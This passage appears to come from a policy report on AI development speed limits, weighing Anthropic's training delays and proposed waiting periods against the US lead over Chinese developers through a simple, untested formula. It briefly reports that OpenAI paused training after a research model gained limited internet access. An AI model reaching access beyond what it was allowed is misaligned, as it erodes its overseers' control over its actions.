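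The November essay is more specific and sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a significantly stronger model to help build later models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it, and an agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of this, a 14-day wait that Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes as experimental. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security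 for the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), and that no incident had forced the delay. Faisal's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend those weeks refining them. Outsiders cannot rule this out, though embedded evaluators could, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

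### How much time the limits take

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how long each of these limits would delay progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

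The six-week delay of one pretraining run would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The setback is small because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models in the meantime, and the next run will benefit from what they find. A waiting period slows the research itself, because researchers can't use the best available assistant until it ends. Once AI does most of the research, each generation starts building the next one late, which is presumably why more time is lost by the second milestone than by the first.

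Several assumptions raise the waiting-period estimates. The estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid some of the wait by improving its models in small steps. The estimates also assume that AI contributes heavily to research. If it contributes less, keeping the newest model from researchers would delay research less. The figures are also medians of very wide distributions.

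OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times in response to problems. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even if OpenAI lost all of that time, the total delay was under four weeks.

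The government's ban on two of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of them, Fable 5, had been on sale for three days when the ban began. The ban covered only release, so Anthropic could keep training its next model.

Many safety rules add more expense than delay. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that the rules then under discussion would add only about 1% to the cost of training a model. If a country can afford ten times as much computing power as its rival, a 1% surcharge reduces that advantage to about 9.9 times. The estimate covers tests, reports and audits, but not rules meant to make developers wait.

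### Would the leader still be ahead?

A simple formula combines the lead, the delay and follower dependence, the share of the leader's delay that also delays the rival:

remaining lead = lead − (1 − follower dependence) × delay

The formula and results below are original to this report, and nobody has tested them as a forecast. The table assumes a five-month delay, the top of the AI Futures Project's range of delays for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

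| Follower dependence | Remaining lead, starting from 7 months | Remaining lead, starting from 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 months | 1 month behind |
| 0.2 | 3 months | Level |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

A five-month delay would leave the United States ahead if its lead is seven months, even if China loses no time. With a four-month lead, the outcome depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. Five months is the longest available estimate of the delay. For the race to automate AI research, the expected delay is two months, so a four-month lead would keep the United States ahead however much Chinese developers rely on American ones.

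By this formula, the longest a leader can delay without being overtaken is its lead divided by (1 − follower dependence). A four-month lead allows a delay of four months if dependence is 0 and eight months if it is 0.5. A seven-month lead allows seven and 14 months respectively. The extra year that Amodei hoped for would be possible only with a seven-month lead and a dependence of 0.5, and would leave the United States one month ahead. Two extra years would be too long in all four cases.

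All this applies to limits that bind every American developer. When one company waits alone, the next American company takes the lead. Amodei writes that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could lose first place among them by waiting six weeks, without China getting closer to the American frontier. The company that waits bears nearly all the risk, so it has good reason to want a law that covers its competitors.

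The formula also treats every month as equal, but a month matters more when AI is improving faster. According to scaling01, time horizons (the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time) have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long as its rival. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long, and each month of delay would set the leader back twice as many doublings. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind the closed frontier, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now".

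Acceleration could also make the lead grow, since American developers have better models and their research may speed up first. A pause at that point would lose some of that growth as well as the months, so the formula would understate the loss.

### What makes a rival depend on the leader

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, point out that the present gap matters less than the gap there would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models.

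Chinese developers depend on American ones most directly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers or has the stronger model grade its model's work. Neither is possible until the stronger model is available, so delaying an American release also delays any Chinese copy of it.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from training on American models, known as distillation. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it, but analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said it was not the only explanation. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. scaling01 suggests distillation as one possible reason. Others are that catching up is easier than leading and that the index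 measures skills that are easy to train for. Looking only at the two Chinese companies that grew fastest may also be misleading.

Hacking skills offer a partial test of how much rivals depend on copying, since Anthropic's filters leave them little to copy on that subject. Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, which fits the theory that Moonshot partly distilled it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, because it was about two months closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall. Dependence values of 0.5 and 0.2 are therefore both guesses.

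Rivals also depend on the leader to show which methods work, as OpenAI's o1 did for reasoning models. Smuggled chips reduce that dependence by letting Chinese developers run more experiments of their own. Although the chips are American, they work just as well while American developers are waiting. More chips would put China closer behind the leader and make it less dependent, and both would make it riskier for the leader to slow down.

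A rival that stole the weights of the best American model would immediately have all of that model's abilities without repeating the research, which could end the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly meant to make such theft harder. If the extra security prevented even one theft, the delay would protect far more of the lead than it used up.

Measures against copying lengthen the lead but make rivals less dependent on the leader, so a delay by the leader slows them less. Suppose a crackdown on distillation raised the lead from four months to nine, the figure in Ahmed's report, and cut dependence from 0.5 to 0.2. After a five-month delay, the leader would be five months ahead, compared with 1.5 without the crackdown. With these numbers, the crackdown helps for any delay short enough to keep the leader in front.

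The lead also depends on computing power, and American developers have more of it. More and newer chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, and let a company run more copies of a finished model. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence say that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. Export controls are meant to preserve this difference. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports to restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

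### Is the lead too short?

Lifland supports slowing down but thinks Amodei's plan relies too little on cooperation from China. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

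The arithmetic supports his view of long delays. With a seven-month lead, the United States would still be ahead after a three-year delay only if more than 80% of that delay also slowed China, and copying alone is very unlikely to have so large an effect. A treaty could, because it would also require Chinese developers to wait. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly, but Lifland doubts that would be enough time to learn, with high confidence, how to align a system much more capable than people.

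Others think the United States has almost no lead left. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote after the release of Kimi K3 that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. If the gap is that small, the United States could delay five months and stay ahead only if China were delayed by at least 90% as long, and nearly any binding limit on pace would let China take first place.

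Fedasiuk's case is strongest in programming, where scaling01 also found Kimi K3 comparable to the best American models. It is weaker for general ability. In Epoch AI's early results, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on a set of hard mathematics problems, and it was far worse at hacking than the best models. Even so, a leader cannot safely plan around the average estimate. If the true lead might be anywhere from six weeks to nine months, a five-month delay is riskier than a shorter one that the government can extend after measuring the gap again.

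### The promise Anthropic gave up

Competition can also weaken a limit before it has delayed anyone. From 2023, Anthropic's policy was not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, which Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. More than a thousand people later signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers cited this decision.

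Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run. The two decisions are less contradictory than they look, because a company under competitive pressure can accept a short delay much more easily than an open-ended one. The old commitment could have stopped Anthropic for as long as its safeguards fell short, however far its rivals advanced. The November delay lasts six weeks unless Anthropic chooses to extend it, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it sets the company back by a few days of progress.

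Anthropic's nearest competitors are American companies within a few months of it at most, and they would take its customers long before a Chinese company did. Congress could relieve most of this competitive pressure by imposing safety limits on all of them at once, without China's agreement.
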